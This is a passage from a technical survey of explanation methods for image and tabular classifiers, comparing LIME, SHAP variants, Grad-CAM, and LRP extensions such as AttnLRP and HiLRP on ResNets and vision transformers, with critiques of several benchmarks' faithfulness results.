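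Lindl and colleagues checked how realistic the masked images were by measuring the distance between 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 masked copies in the internal features of the network they were explaining. The distance was 30.5 with mean colours, 56.5 with DeepFill and 6.7 with LaMa. Inpainting therefore doesn't always make masked images more realistic, since images filled by DeepFill, the older network, were further from real ones than images with flat patches of colour.

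A good inpainter can also restore the object it is meant to remove. Quickshift left thin borders around some rose hips, and LaMa used them to paint the fruit back in. Extending the hidden area by 8 pixels in every direction removed these borders, and the network's confidence dropped sharply. With such extensions, filling with LaMa revealed the band-aid that the eight fixed fillings had missed.

The same effect can occur without leftover borders. If LIME hides one eye of a face, an inpainter will probably paint another eye, the prediction will hardly change, and the eye will score close to zero even if the network relies on it. The score measures what the segment adds beyond what its surroundings already show, much like realistic filling for tables.

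Inpainting is also slower, because every copy has to pass through a second network. If LaMa takes 20 milliseconds per copy, the 10-second explanation takes 30 seconds. For most photographs, a faster precaution is to run the explanation with two very different fillings, such as grey and a strong blur, and trust only the segments that score highly with both.

### Splitting only the regions that matter

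Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapBPT* that LIME with a fixed segmentation uses as many model calls on empty sky as on the bird, and cannot refine a poor segmentation later. Hierarchical methods start with a few large regions and divide the important ones further.

The SHAP library's partition explainer cuts the image in half along its longer side. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the whole image, 0 for the fully hidden image, 0.8 for the left half alone and 0.3 for the right half alone. The left half adds 0.8 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed after the right half, so its score is the average, 0.7. The same calculation gives the right half a score of 0.2.

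The explainer then cuts each half again and tests the pieces with and without the other half, which it always shows or hides as a whole. The results are therefore Owen values, as with clustered columns. According to SHAP's documentation, they match ordinary Shapley values for linear models.

Because every piece is tested in both situations, the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of regions. Two regions take 2 calls beyond the first two predictions, four regions take 10, and 64 regions take 2,730. Scoring all 50,176 pixels this way would take about 1.7 billion calls, or more than six months. In practice, the user limits the number of calls, and the explainer uses them to divide the regions with the highest scores. When it reaches the limit, it spreads the score of each undivided region evenly over that region's pixels.

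Straight cuts often run through the middle of an object. ShapBPT merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, then cuts along their borders. Using 574 photographs and a ResNet-50, Rashid and colleagues found that it matched the objects' outlines better than the partition explainer did. In tests of faithfulness, ShapBPT did better on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. In a study with 20 students, ShapBPT's map came first in 51% of rankings and the partition explainer's in 6%, but these rankings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

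### h-SHAP and the one infected cell

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) saves far more model calls by making a strong assumption. The method, h-SHAP, divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values from all 16 coalitions. It drops every quadrant that scores zero and repeats this on each of the others, with the rest of the image hidden. If k of the n smallest regions matter, it needs at most 16 × k × log₄(n) calls. For one relevant region out of 64, that is at most 48 calls.

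h-SHAP assumes that an image is positive if at least one region contains the target, just as a blood sample is infected if one cell is. The Shapley values then give each relevant region an equal share and all others zero. h-SHAP finds exactly these values if the assumption holds down to the smallest region.

The assumption fails when the regions are smaller than the object. On malaria images, h-SHAP's maps failed at patches of 5 by 5 pixels because the network cannot recognise an infection from a fragment of a cell. A cell on the border between two quadrants can cause the same failure, though shifting the grid and averaging the results would help. The assumption is also doubtful for a network that recognises a dog by combining head, legs and fur.

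Teneggi and colleagues tested h-SHAP on tasks that suit it, where the targets were infected cells, green traffic lights, and crosses among other shapes. It was 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley methods and located the targets more accurately. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but its maps were less accurate.

| Method | Model calls | Time at 10 ms per call |
|---|---|---|
| h-SHAP, 64 regions, one relevant | at most 48 | 0.5 s |
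| h-SHAP, 64 regions, five relevant | at most 240 | 2.4 s |
| Partition explainer, budget of 500 calls | 500 | 5 s |
| LIME, 50 segments | 1,000 | 10 s |
| KernelSHAP, 50 segments | 2,148 | 21 s |
| Partition explainer, all 64 regions | 2,730 | 27 s |

### When segments are worth the calls

Grad-CAM remains the better starting point for a ResNet-50 whose internals are open. When a service returns only predictions, segment-based explanations are the obvious choice. The partition explainer with a few hundred model calls is a sensible start there, or h-SHAP if a single small finding decides the label.

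LIME and SHAP also help when the other methods don't support the model. Rashid and colleagues explained a system that detects damaged hazelnuts by reconstructing each photo and measuring the error. Grad-CAM-style methods did not apply because the system outputs this error measure rather than a class score. The LRP software they used could not handle one of their transformer networks.

Someone who can compute a model's gradients but wants scores for segments can add up the Integrated Gradients within each segment. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that these sums approximate LIME's scores for smooth models, with 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 model calls. On the Inception network, the two methods shared roughly half of their top five segments, which is well above chance but too few to treat them as interchangeable.

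Segments are most useful for questions about particular regions. Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia detector relies on the metal tokens in its X-rays. A radiologist could outline eight regions, such as each lung, the heart and the token. Eight regions have only 256 coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values takes 2.6 seconds with one filling for the hidden regions and about ten seconds with four.

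## Vision transformers: which methods still work when the architecture changes

Segment-based explanations run on any image classifier, but Grad-CAM and LRP depend on a network's internals, which differ between vision transformers and ResNet-50. Grad-CAM still locates the object on most vision transformers. However, it fails on one family, and on the best-known design it returns a blank map if the user picks the wrong layer. LRP cannot run on vision transformers without new rules.

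### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a *token*. ViT-B/16, the standard example, uses 16 × 16 pixel patches, so a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network adds a *class token*, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the other tokens. After 12 blocks of layers, it computes the class scores from this token alone.

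Tokens exchange information through *attention*. Suppose the class token attends to two patches, one showing an ear and the other grass. The network computes a match score for each patch, say 1.1 and 0, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, here 0.75 and 0.25. Each patch also has a *value*. If the ear's value is 4 and the grass's is 0, the class token receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Real networks do this with long lists of numbers and several sets of weights at once.

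Grad-CAM can use ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens as its feature map once they are arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. After the last block, however, the network classifies the image using only the class token, so changing a patch token there has no effect, every gradient is zero and the map is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use the patch tokens as they enter the last block, where they still affect the class token through attention. For example, if the class token gives a patch showing an ear an attention weight of 0.75, raising that patch's value from 4 to 5 raises its contribution to the class token from 3 to 3.75.

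Later designs such as Swin limit attention to small windows and repeatedly merge neighbouring patches. Swin ends with a 7 by 7 grid and averages it before the final layer, much as ResNet-50 does, so this grid is a natural input for Grad-CAM.

The LRP rules for ResNet-50 cover layers that multiply activations by fixed weights, but attention multiplies activations by other activations. Normalization layers are also harder to handle because a transformer computes their averages from the current image, so software can't merge these layers into the weights beforehand. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalization layers as the main reasons simple gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

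LIME and KernelSHAP work on vision transformers without changes. Because attention works with any number of tokens, someone with access to a plain vision transformer can also hide a segment by dropping its patches instead of painting over them.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, using photographs from ImageNet-S, which has an exact outline of each object. Six of the methods, including GradientSHAP, use gradients at the pixels. The others are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME, RISE, occlusion (which slides a blank square over the image), a transformer version of LRP called AttnLRP, and *Attention Rollout*. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. The study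 did not test KernelSHAP.

The table gives two localization scores. The pointing score is the share of hits in the pointing game, which uses a box around the object. The mask score is the share of the map's total intensity inside the object's outline. VarGrad, included for comparison, measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when noise is added to the image.

| Network | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | LIME, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, mask |
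|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention in windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Windows and a sparse global grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
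| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| *Random map* | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

*Linear attention* replaces the softmax with a formula that takes less computation on large images. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point.

The pointing scores overstate Grad-CAM's performance. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6. A fixed bright spot in the centre, drawn without looking at the image, scores close to the maximum, according to *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by four of the benchmark's five authors. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's pointing score is 1.00 but its mask score is 0.51, and VarGrad's mask score equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

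Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score in their benchmark, which probably favours Grad-CAM. Strong evidence against a class is then highlighted in the same way as evidence for it. This can hurt methods with signed scores, such as LIME and AttnLRP, while Grad-CAM has already removed its negative values.

LIME's lowest score was 0.80, the best minimum among the 11 methods that ran on every network. It scored 0.87 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.70 for GradientSHAP and 0.64 for Attention Rollout.

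### How far the rankings carry over

The rankings of methods on two different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and shuffled rankings give about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for nearly all of the disagreement between those two networks. The correlation between the networks' pointing scores is 0.17 across all eleven methods, but 0.87 when these two are left out. So a team that moves from ResNet-50 to EfficientViT has to reconsider Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, but the order of the other methods changes little.

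The number of images behind these scores is uncertain. The benchmark reports 1,000, but *HiLRP* prints identical pointing scores for 11 of the 13 methods and gives the size of its full benchmark grid as 100. With 100 images, a score of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.05, so Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 might be no worse than a random point. The drop from 0.98 would still be far too large to be chance.

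### A faithfulness measure that found nothing

The benchmark also included a metric meant to measure faithfulness directly. *Faithfulness correlation* alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the prediction changes more when the altered pixels have higher scores. The averages for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

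This result is unsurprising given the settings. Each run altered 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each image had only 20 runs. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues measured a typical spread of 0.234, so the measure was picking up almost nothing except noise.

*HiLRP* attributes the near-zero averages to the transformers' robustness to masking, since hiding an important region barely changes their predictions. That may contribute, but the averages on ResNet-50 were just as close to zero. Testing larger sets of pixels over more runs might have revealed differences between the methods.

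A second measure, which removes pixels in steps, was inconclusive (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests). On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of which regions the maps highlight and how stable they are, but weak evidence of what the networks use to make their predictions.

### Running times

| Method | Time per image | Time for 10,000 images |
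|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms | 4.4 min |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 ms | 5.5 min |
| AttnLRP (ViT-B/16 only) | 57.4 ms | 9.6 min |
| RISE | 670 ms | 1.9 h |
| LIME | 1,488 ms | 4.1 h |
| Occlusion | 11,011 ms | 31 h |

These times are averages on a single GPU. Small differences mean little, because SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds and a single plain gradient took 31.9, even though SmoothGrad averages several gradients and should take longer. The 56-fold gap between LIME and Grad-CAM is real and matters for an archive of scans, but someone checking one prediction will hardly notice a second and a half.

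### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.49 while Grad-CAM scored 0.93 from the same layer. The two methods differ in how they turn gradients into weights. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, so fluctuations in opposite directions mostly cancel. Grad-CAM++ first calculates a separate weight for each cell:

$$\frac{s}{2s+t}$$

Here s is the second derivative of the class score with respect to the cell's activation, and t is the third derivative multiplied by the sum of the map's activations. On a network like ResNet-50, where the score depends on a simple average of the map, both s and t are positive and the weight stays between 0 and 0.5.

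If t is negative, the denominator can come close to zero. With s = 1, a t of −1.9 gives a weight of 10 and a t of −2.1 gives −10. A change in the image too small to see might then turn strong evidence for a class into strong evidence against it.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention among all patches makes this likely. The same softmax normalises the class token's attention to every patch, so the third-order term combines many influences with different signs, and these can cancel 2s. When attention stays within a window, only a few neighbours contribute and the denominator stays safely above zero.

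Their stability test is consistent with this explanation. They changed each of 100 images slightly and recorded the largest resulting change in the map. On Swin-B, the median of these changes was 0.18 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, with one image reaching 523. On MaxViT-S, which also connects distant patches, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

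The denominators were not measured, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The results also depend on the software. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main benchmark, which used a different implementation, compared with 0.27 in this rerun. Grad-CAM++ gains almost nothing on Swin and is unreliable on ViT-B/16.

### Two explanations for the failure on EfficientViT

The benchmark and the HiLRP paper give incompatible explanations for Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. According to *HiLRP*, linear attention leaves no spatial feature map at the end of the network for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues checked the output and found a 7-by-7 map, the same size as Swin's.

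The benchmark's account is more convincing because it rests on a measurement, and because Grad-CAM could not have produced the scores of 0.70 and 0.55 that both papers report without a map. According to the benchmark, linear attention lets every cell draw on the whole image, so the cells become too similar and Grad-CAM produces a sharp peak in the wrong place. The variation across the map, relative to its average, was 0.29 on EfficientViT, compared with 0.56 on Swin.

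This comparison used only 20 images. Flat features alone don't explain why the peak lands on the background. Neither paper includes HiResCAM, which would show whether Grad-CAM's averaging is part of the problem.

### A study in which Grad-CAM did no better than chance

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, reached a much less favourable result for Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. They trained a small one, ViT-Tiny, to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers from maps of the chips that had failed. In a deletion test, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order worked no better than removing them at random, while Attention Rollout did far better. The benchmark had the two methods the other way round:

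| | Benchmark | Wafer study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ViT-B/16, pretrained | ViT-Tiny, trained from scratch |
| Images | Photographs, 224 × 224 | Wafer maps, 64 × 64 |
| Patches | 196 | 256 |
| Layer used for Grad-CAM | Normalization at the start of the last block | Last block |
| Test | Pointing game (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.492 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.480 |
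| Attention Rollout | 0.64 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM's result is most likely due to the layer it was applied to. ViT-Tiny also classifies from the class token alone, so if the software used the patch tokens output by the last block, their gradients were all zero. One example in the paper shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this model, which Jia and colleagues describe as expected for a network without convolutions. A blank map gives every pixel the same score, so the deletion test removes pixels in an arbitrary order and should give a result close to random.

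The choice of layer can't explain everything, because Grad-CAM also did about as badly as random on the two convolutional networks in the study. It scored 0.486 on ResNet-18, against 0.498 for random, and 0.544 on DenseNet-121, against 0.508. A likely cause is the small size of the images. Swin's last map has only 2 by 2 cells for a 64 by 64 image, and standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink the image by the same factor. A map with four cells can do little more than highlight one quadrant of the wafer, and Jia and colleagues found that the heat maps stayed in one quadrant regardless of the defect.

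The results also depend on the metric. The pointing game tests a single pixel and uses large, central objects, so a rough blob scores well. Deletion, where lower scores are better, depends on the order of all the pixels and on what replaces them. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, Attention Rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 had the best score, 0.559. RISE, with 4,000 model calls per image, scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four networks in the original test, so the networks were not hard to explain.

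Attention Rollout's advantage did not hold for photographs. In the same paper, a pretrained ViT-Tiny was tested on detecting defects in product photographs. Its Attention Rollout maps overlapped best with the marked defects, but had the worst deletion score (0.770) of the four networks' architecture-specific methods.

Su and Luo (2026) tested faithfulness on ViT-B/16 in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. Their method, BiCAM, adapts Grad-CAM to the class token. In each of the last eight blocks, it multiplies a patch's attention weight by its value and by the gradient at the class token, then adds up the results. It keeps negative scores, so patches showing an elephant can count for "elephant" and against "zebra".

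The test removed the 196 patches one at a time, once from highest score to lowest and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. On ImageNet photographs, the gap was 0.38 for BiCAM, 0.37 for an earlier method of the same kind, 0.34 for a version of LRP and 0.27 for Attention Rollout. Gradients can therefore give fairly faithful maps on ViT-B/16 if the method takes them from a point where the patches still affect the result. The test did not include ordinary Grad-CAM.

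BiCAM's results depend heavily on one setting, a factor that softens the attention weights. On the VOC photographs, the overlap with the object was 0.37 at a factor of 2 but only 0.11 at 1 and 0.21 at 3. Su and Luo chose the factor using the same dataset, so their ImageNet results are better evidence.

### AttnLRP: rules for products and the softmax

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers covered attention but left out the layers between the attention steps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules for the whole network.

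AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product of two activations equally between the two factors. In the ear example, the class token received 3, all of it from the ear. If the class token's relevance is also 3, the ear's value and its attention weight each get 1.5.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a straight line around the current match scores, which gives

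$$R_{z_j}=z_j\Bigl(R_{a_j}-a_j\sum_k R_{a_k}\Bigr)$$

where z_j is the match score of patch j, a_j is its attention weight and R is relevance. The ear's match score gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41, and the grass gets zero because its match score is zero. The match scores are themselves products, so the first rule splits the 0.41 again and passes it down to the tokens.

At this stage, 1.91 of the original 3 points are left. The other 1.09 belong to the constant term of the straight line, much like the share LRP assigns to a bias. *HiLRP* treats the attention weights as fixed instead, so all 3 points go to the ear's value. In the paper's tests on real networks, fixing the weights kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for the softmax rule.

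Holding the attention weights fixed assigns no relevance to a patch that only influences where the class token attends. The HiLRP paper also reports better localization for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, with a pointing score of 0.78 against 0.70 for HiLRP. AttnLRP's softmax rule is needed to explain why the network attended to the ear, but fixing the weights is the better choice when the scores must add up to the model's output.

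Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives they tested, including on vision transformers, and that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Transformers add information about each patch's position to its token, and *Revisiting LRP* points out that the LRP methods before it ignore the relevance that belongs to this information. If the patch's content contributes 3 to a number in the token and its position contributes 1, a quarter of that number's relevance belongs to the position.

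### Maps that look right and add up to zero

AttnLRP has no rules for the parts that Swin and similar networks add, such as patch merging. Software may then fall back on multiplying each activation by its gradient, which can make the relevance vanish at a normalization layer.

Suppose a simplified normalization layer divides two activations, 3 and 1, by their sum, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient of the first output is 1/16 for the first activation and −3/16 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives contributions of 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to zero although the output is 0.75. Contributions calculated this way add up to zero in any layer whose output stays the same when all its inputs grow by the same factor. Treating the sum of 4 as a constant solves the problem, because the first activation then contributes 0.75 and the second contributes zero.

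The faulty scores still have their maximum in the right place, so a localization test won't detect the error. *HiLRP* demonstrates this on 100 images by extending AttnLRP without adding the missing rules. A sum of 1.00 in the table means that the pixel scores add up exactly to the class score:

| Network | AttnLRP without the missing rules: pointing | AttnLRP without the missing rules: sum | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum |
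|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On Swin-B, the faulty version had the higher pointing score of the two, although its relevance was three times too large.

HiLRP is described as conservation-valid because its rules preserve relevance between tokens, but on EfficientViT-B1 the pixel scores add up to only 13% of the class score. A pixel's score therefore can't be read as its share of the prediction.

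### HiLRP's four types of operation

HiLRP avoids writing new rules for each architecture. It sorts every step of a vision transformer into one of four types:

| Type of operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Computing values, merging patches, averaging | Epsilon or gamma rule |
| Product of activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as fixed and pass all relevance through the other |
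| Normalization or gate | Softmax, normalization layers | Treat the divisor or gate as a constant |
| Reordering | Dividing the grid into windows, shifting them | Move the relevance along with the numbers |

Patch merging only places four neighbouring tokens side by side and multiplies them by fixed weights, so the first and last rules cover it. If each step conserves relevance, any sequence of steps does too, apart from the effects of biases and the small constants that prevent division by zero. A new network made of these four types of operation therefore needs no new mathematics, only a label for each layer's type.

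The paper also compares the maps with sampled Shapley values for image segments, which is closer to a test of faithfulness than pointing is. On EfficientViT-B2, where Grad-CAM also missed the object, its rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.08, compared with 0.42 for HiLRP. On Swin-T, the two methods were practically equal (0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.53 for HiLRP). The test used only 50 images.

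HiLRP still needs some tuning because its maps change with γ. On EfficientViT-B2, a small γ also makes the relevance far too large. The method was least convincing on MobileViT-v2, where one layer normalizes over the whole image and the paper found no satisfactory rule for it. Networks that pass information along a sequence instead of using attention would need a fifth type.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies layer-wise relevance propagation to elementary operations rather than whole layers. Deep learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP passes relevance back through that record. Each operation passes relevance on only after receiving it from every operation that used its output. Working at this level also avoids the need for a separate rule for each kind of layer.

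### Choosing a method for a particular transformer

| Transformer | Start with | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, attention among all patches (ViT-B/16) | Grad-CAM at the start of the last block; AttnLRP for finer detail | Grad-CAM after the last block; Grad-CAM++ |
| Windows or merged patches (Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT) | Grad-CAM on the final grid | AttnLRP without rules for merging |
| Linear attention (EfficientViT) | LIME or KernelSHAP on segments; HiLRP if the internals are open | Grad-CAM |

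A trained explainer is rarely worthwhile for vision transformers. Su and Luo cite 19 hours of training per dataset for ViT-Shapley, which estimates Shapley values for patches. LIME takes 1.5 seconds per image, so if the hardware is similar, ViT-Shapley saves time only after about 46,000 images.

For LRP methods, the most useful check is to divide the sum of the pixel scores by the class score. A result near zero or well above 1 reveals a missing rule that isn't visible in the map. To check Grad-CAM on an unfamiliar transformer, a team can run LIME on 50 images, which takes little more than a minute, and look for cases where the two methods highlight different regions. Hiding each region in turn and rerunning the model gives some evidence of which one the model relies on.

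## Slow and fast explanations compared for faithfulness

KernelSHAP and LIME can take a thousand times as long as LRP on the same network. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scored existing methods with ten faithfulness metrics on 12 tasks, and the sampling methods did not consistently score higher than the faster ones. However, the study gave the sampling methods so few samples that it provides little evidence about how they perform in normal use.

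### Ten metrics on images, text and tables

The tasks cover photographs, retinal scans, film reviews, news articles and two tables. Several of the metrics are versions of the deletion and insertion tests. Others remove sets of features and measure how closely the change in the prediction follows the sum of the removed features' scores. Guo and colleagues ranked all methods on each metric and averaged the ten ranks, so lower numbers are better:

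| Task and model | Methods ranked | LRP | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 15 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 15 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 15 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 15 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | 15 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Photographs, DeiT | 15 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
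| Film reviews, LSTM | 9 | – | – | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 9 | – | – | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| News articles, LSTM | 9 | – | – | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| News articles, transformer | 9 | – | – | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Health survey (table), small network | 9 | – | – | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Wholesale customers (table), small network | 9 | – | – | 8.9 | 2.7 |

LRP did well on the two convolutional networks and badly on DeiT, a vision transformer. Guo and colleagues list only an ε and a γ for LRP and mention no rules for attention, so the lack of such rules is a likely cause of the poor result on DeiT. Readers can't check the rank of 10.2, because the appendix table for photographs on DeiT repeats the scores for retinal scans on EfficientNet.

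KernelSHAP and LIME moved up and down by task. On retinal scans alone, KernelSHAP's average rank ranged from 4.2 to 12.1.

On ResNet-50 with retinal scans, LRP took 9 milliseconds per explanation, Grad-CAM 10, KernelSHAP 63 and LIME 93. LRP appears to be faster and more faithful than the sampling methods.

### The catch: ten samples per explanation

LIME and KernelSHAP were each run with only ten samples. The LIME example with 50 image segments used 1,000, and KernelSHAP's default for an image of 196 patches would be 2,440. With those sample counts, if time grows in proportion to the number of samples, LIME would take about 9 seconds instead of 93 milliseconds, and KernelSHAP about 15 seconds instead of 63 milliseconds.

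The small samples also make both methods look less faithful than they normally are. If each of the 196 patches counts as a feature, ten samples give the regression ten equations for 196 unknown scores. On the wholesale table, KernelSHAP's average rank was 8.9 out of 9. That table's seven columns form only 128 coalitions, so KernelSHAP could have computed exact Shapley values with about that many model calls.

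An explanation can go wrong in two ways:

- ***Estimation error*** is the difference between the scores the software returns and the quantity the method is supposed to compute, such as Shapley values. In a sampling method, more samples reduce it.
- ***Target error*** is the difference between that quantity and what the user wants to know. More samples only make the answer to the wrong question more precise. For example, LIME's quartile bins can reverse the sign of a column's score, and they would still do so with a million samples.

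Guo and colleagues' ranks combine the two errors. KernelSHAP's rank of 12.1 could mean that Shapley values describe this network poorly, or that ten samples were far too few to estimate them.

A fair comparison would use the same model, inputs, features and filling for every method. It could give each method the same computing time, to show which to use when time is short. It could instead increase the number of samples until the scores stop changing. Any unfaithfulness that remains then is target error.

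Guo and colleagues were also promoting their own method, a trained explainer called DeepFaith, which came first or tied for first on all 12 tasks. They selected its training examples with the same ten metrics and trained it to produce scores whose sums follow the changes in the prediction, a property that four of the metrics measure. Its high ranks are therefore unsurprising, and the researchers had little reason to give rival methods favorable settings.

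One of the table results also looks wrong. On the health survey, all eight existing methods had identical scores on four of the ten metrics. One of these was the deletion score, which was 0.875 for all eight and 0.031 for DeepFaith. Eight methods that rank the columns differently should not produce the same deletion score to three decimal places.

### Feature ablation, KernelSHAP and LIME on 32 tables

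Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared feature ablation, LIME and KernelSHAP on 32 tables, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its average and scores the column by how much the prediction drops, which takes about one model call per column. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 samples.

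The table shows three of the study's five metrics. Each range covers the averages for ten groups of models with similar accuracy, on rows that all three models classified correctly:

| Metric | Feature ablation | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.57 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Selectivity, a deletion test (lower is better) | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
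| Average sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation scored highest by a wide margin on the faithfulness estimate, but that metric works much like feature ablation itself. It replaces features and correlates the resulting drops in the model's output with the attribution scores. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity can inflate the correlation.

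For the invented borrower, removing features one at a time lowers the prediction by 50 points for the late payment, 30 for the high balance and 10 for the new job. The ablation scores are these same drops, so their correlation with the drops is exactly 1. The Shapley values of 35, 15 and 10 have a correlation of 0.94 with these drops, even though they are exact. The ablation scores count the joint effect of the late payment and the balance twice, so they add up to 90 points when there are only 60 to explain, but the metric does not penalise this.

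Within each group of models, the three methods differ in average selectivity by at most about 0.04, so it is hard to conclude from this study that any of them is much more faithful than the others.

KernelSHAP's high sensitivity is probably due largely to estimation error. The tables have 93 columns on average, so 200 samples are only about two per column, far fewer than the 74 to 110 in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues. If KernelSHAP draws new coalitions for each slightly changed row, its scores vary even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

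LIME was much more stable but had the lowest faithfulness estimates. Pereira and colleagues suggest that its kernel width may have caused the low estimates. They used a width of 0.1, which may leave too little information about the model in the samples that receive meaningful weight.

### SHAP and LIME on equally good models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations across models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models on each of two tables and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of California house prices and 27 models of wine quality, all based on trees. For 50 test rows per table, they shifted one column at a time and compared the changes in the predictions with the SHAP and LIME scores:

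| | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored column failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation of scores and changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two scores did not match the ratio of the changes | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME did as well as SHAP or slightly better. But the test measures how the prediction responds to a shift, while SHAP measures how the row's values move the prediction away from the average.

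Suppose a model adds 2 points per unit of column A and 1 point per unit of column B. A row has an average value in A and is 3 units above average in B. SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 3, but shifting each column by one unit changes the prediction by 2 points for A and 1 for B. The row fails the test even though its SHAP scores contain no estimation error.

SHAP measures the wrong quantity here for someone who wants to know what would happen if a value changed, but not for someone who wants to know why this prediction differs from the average.

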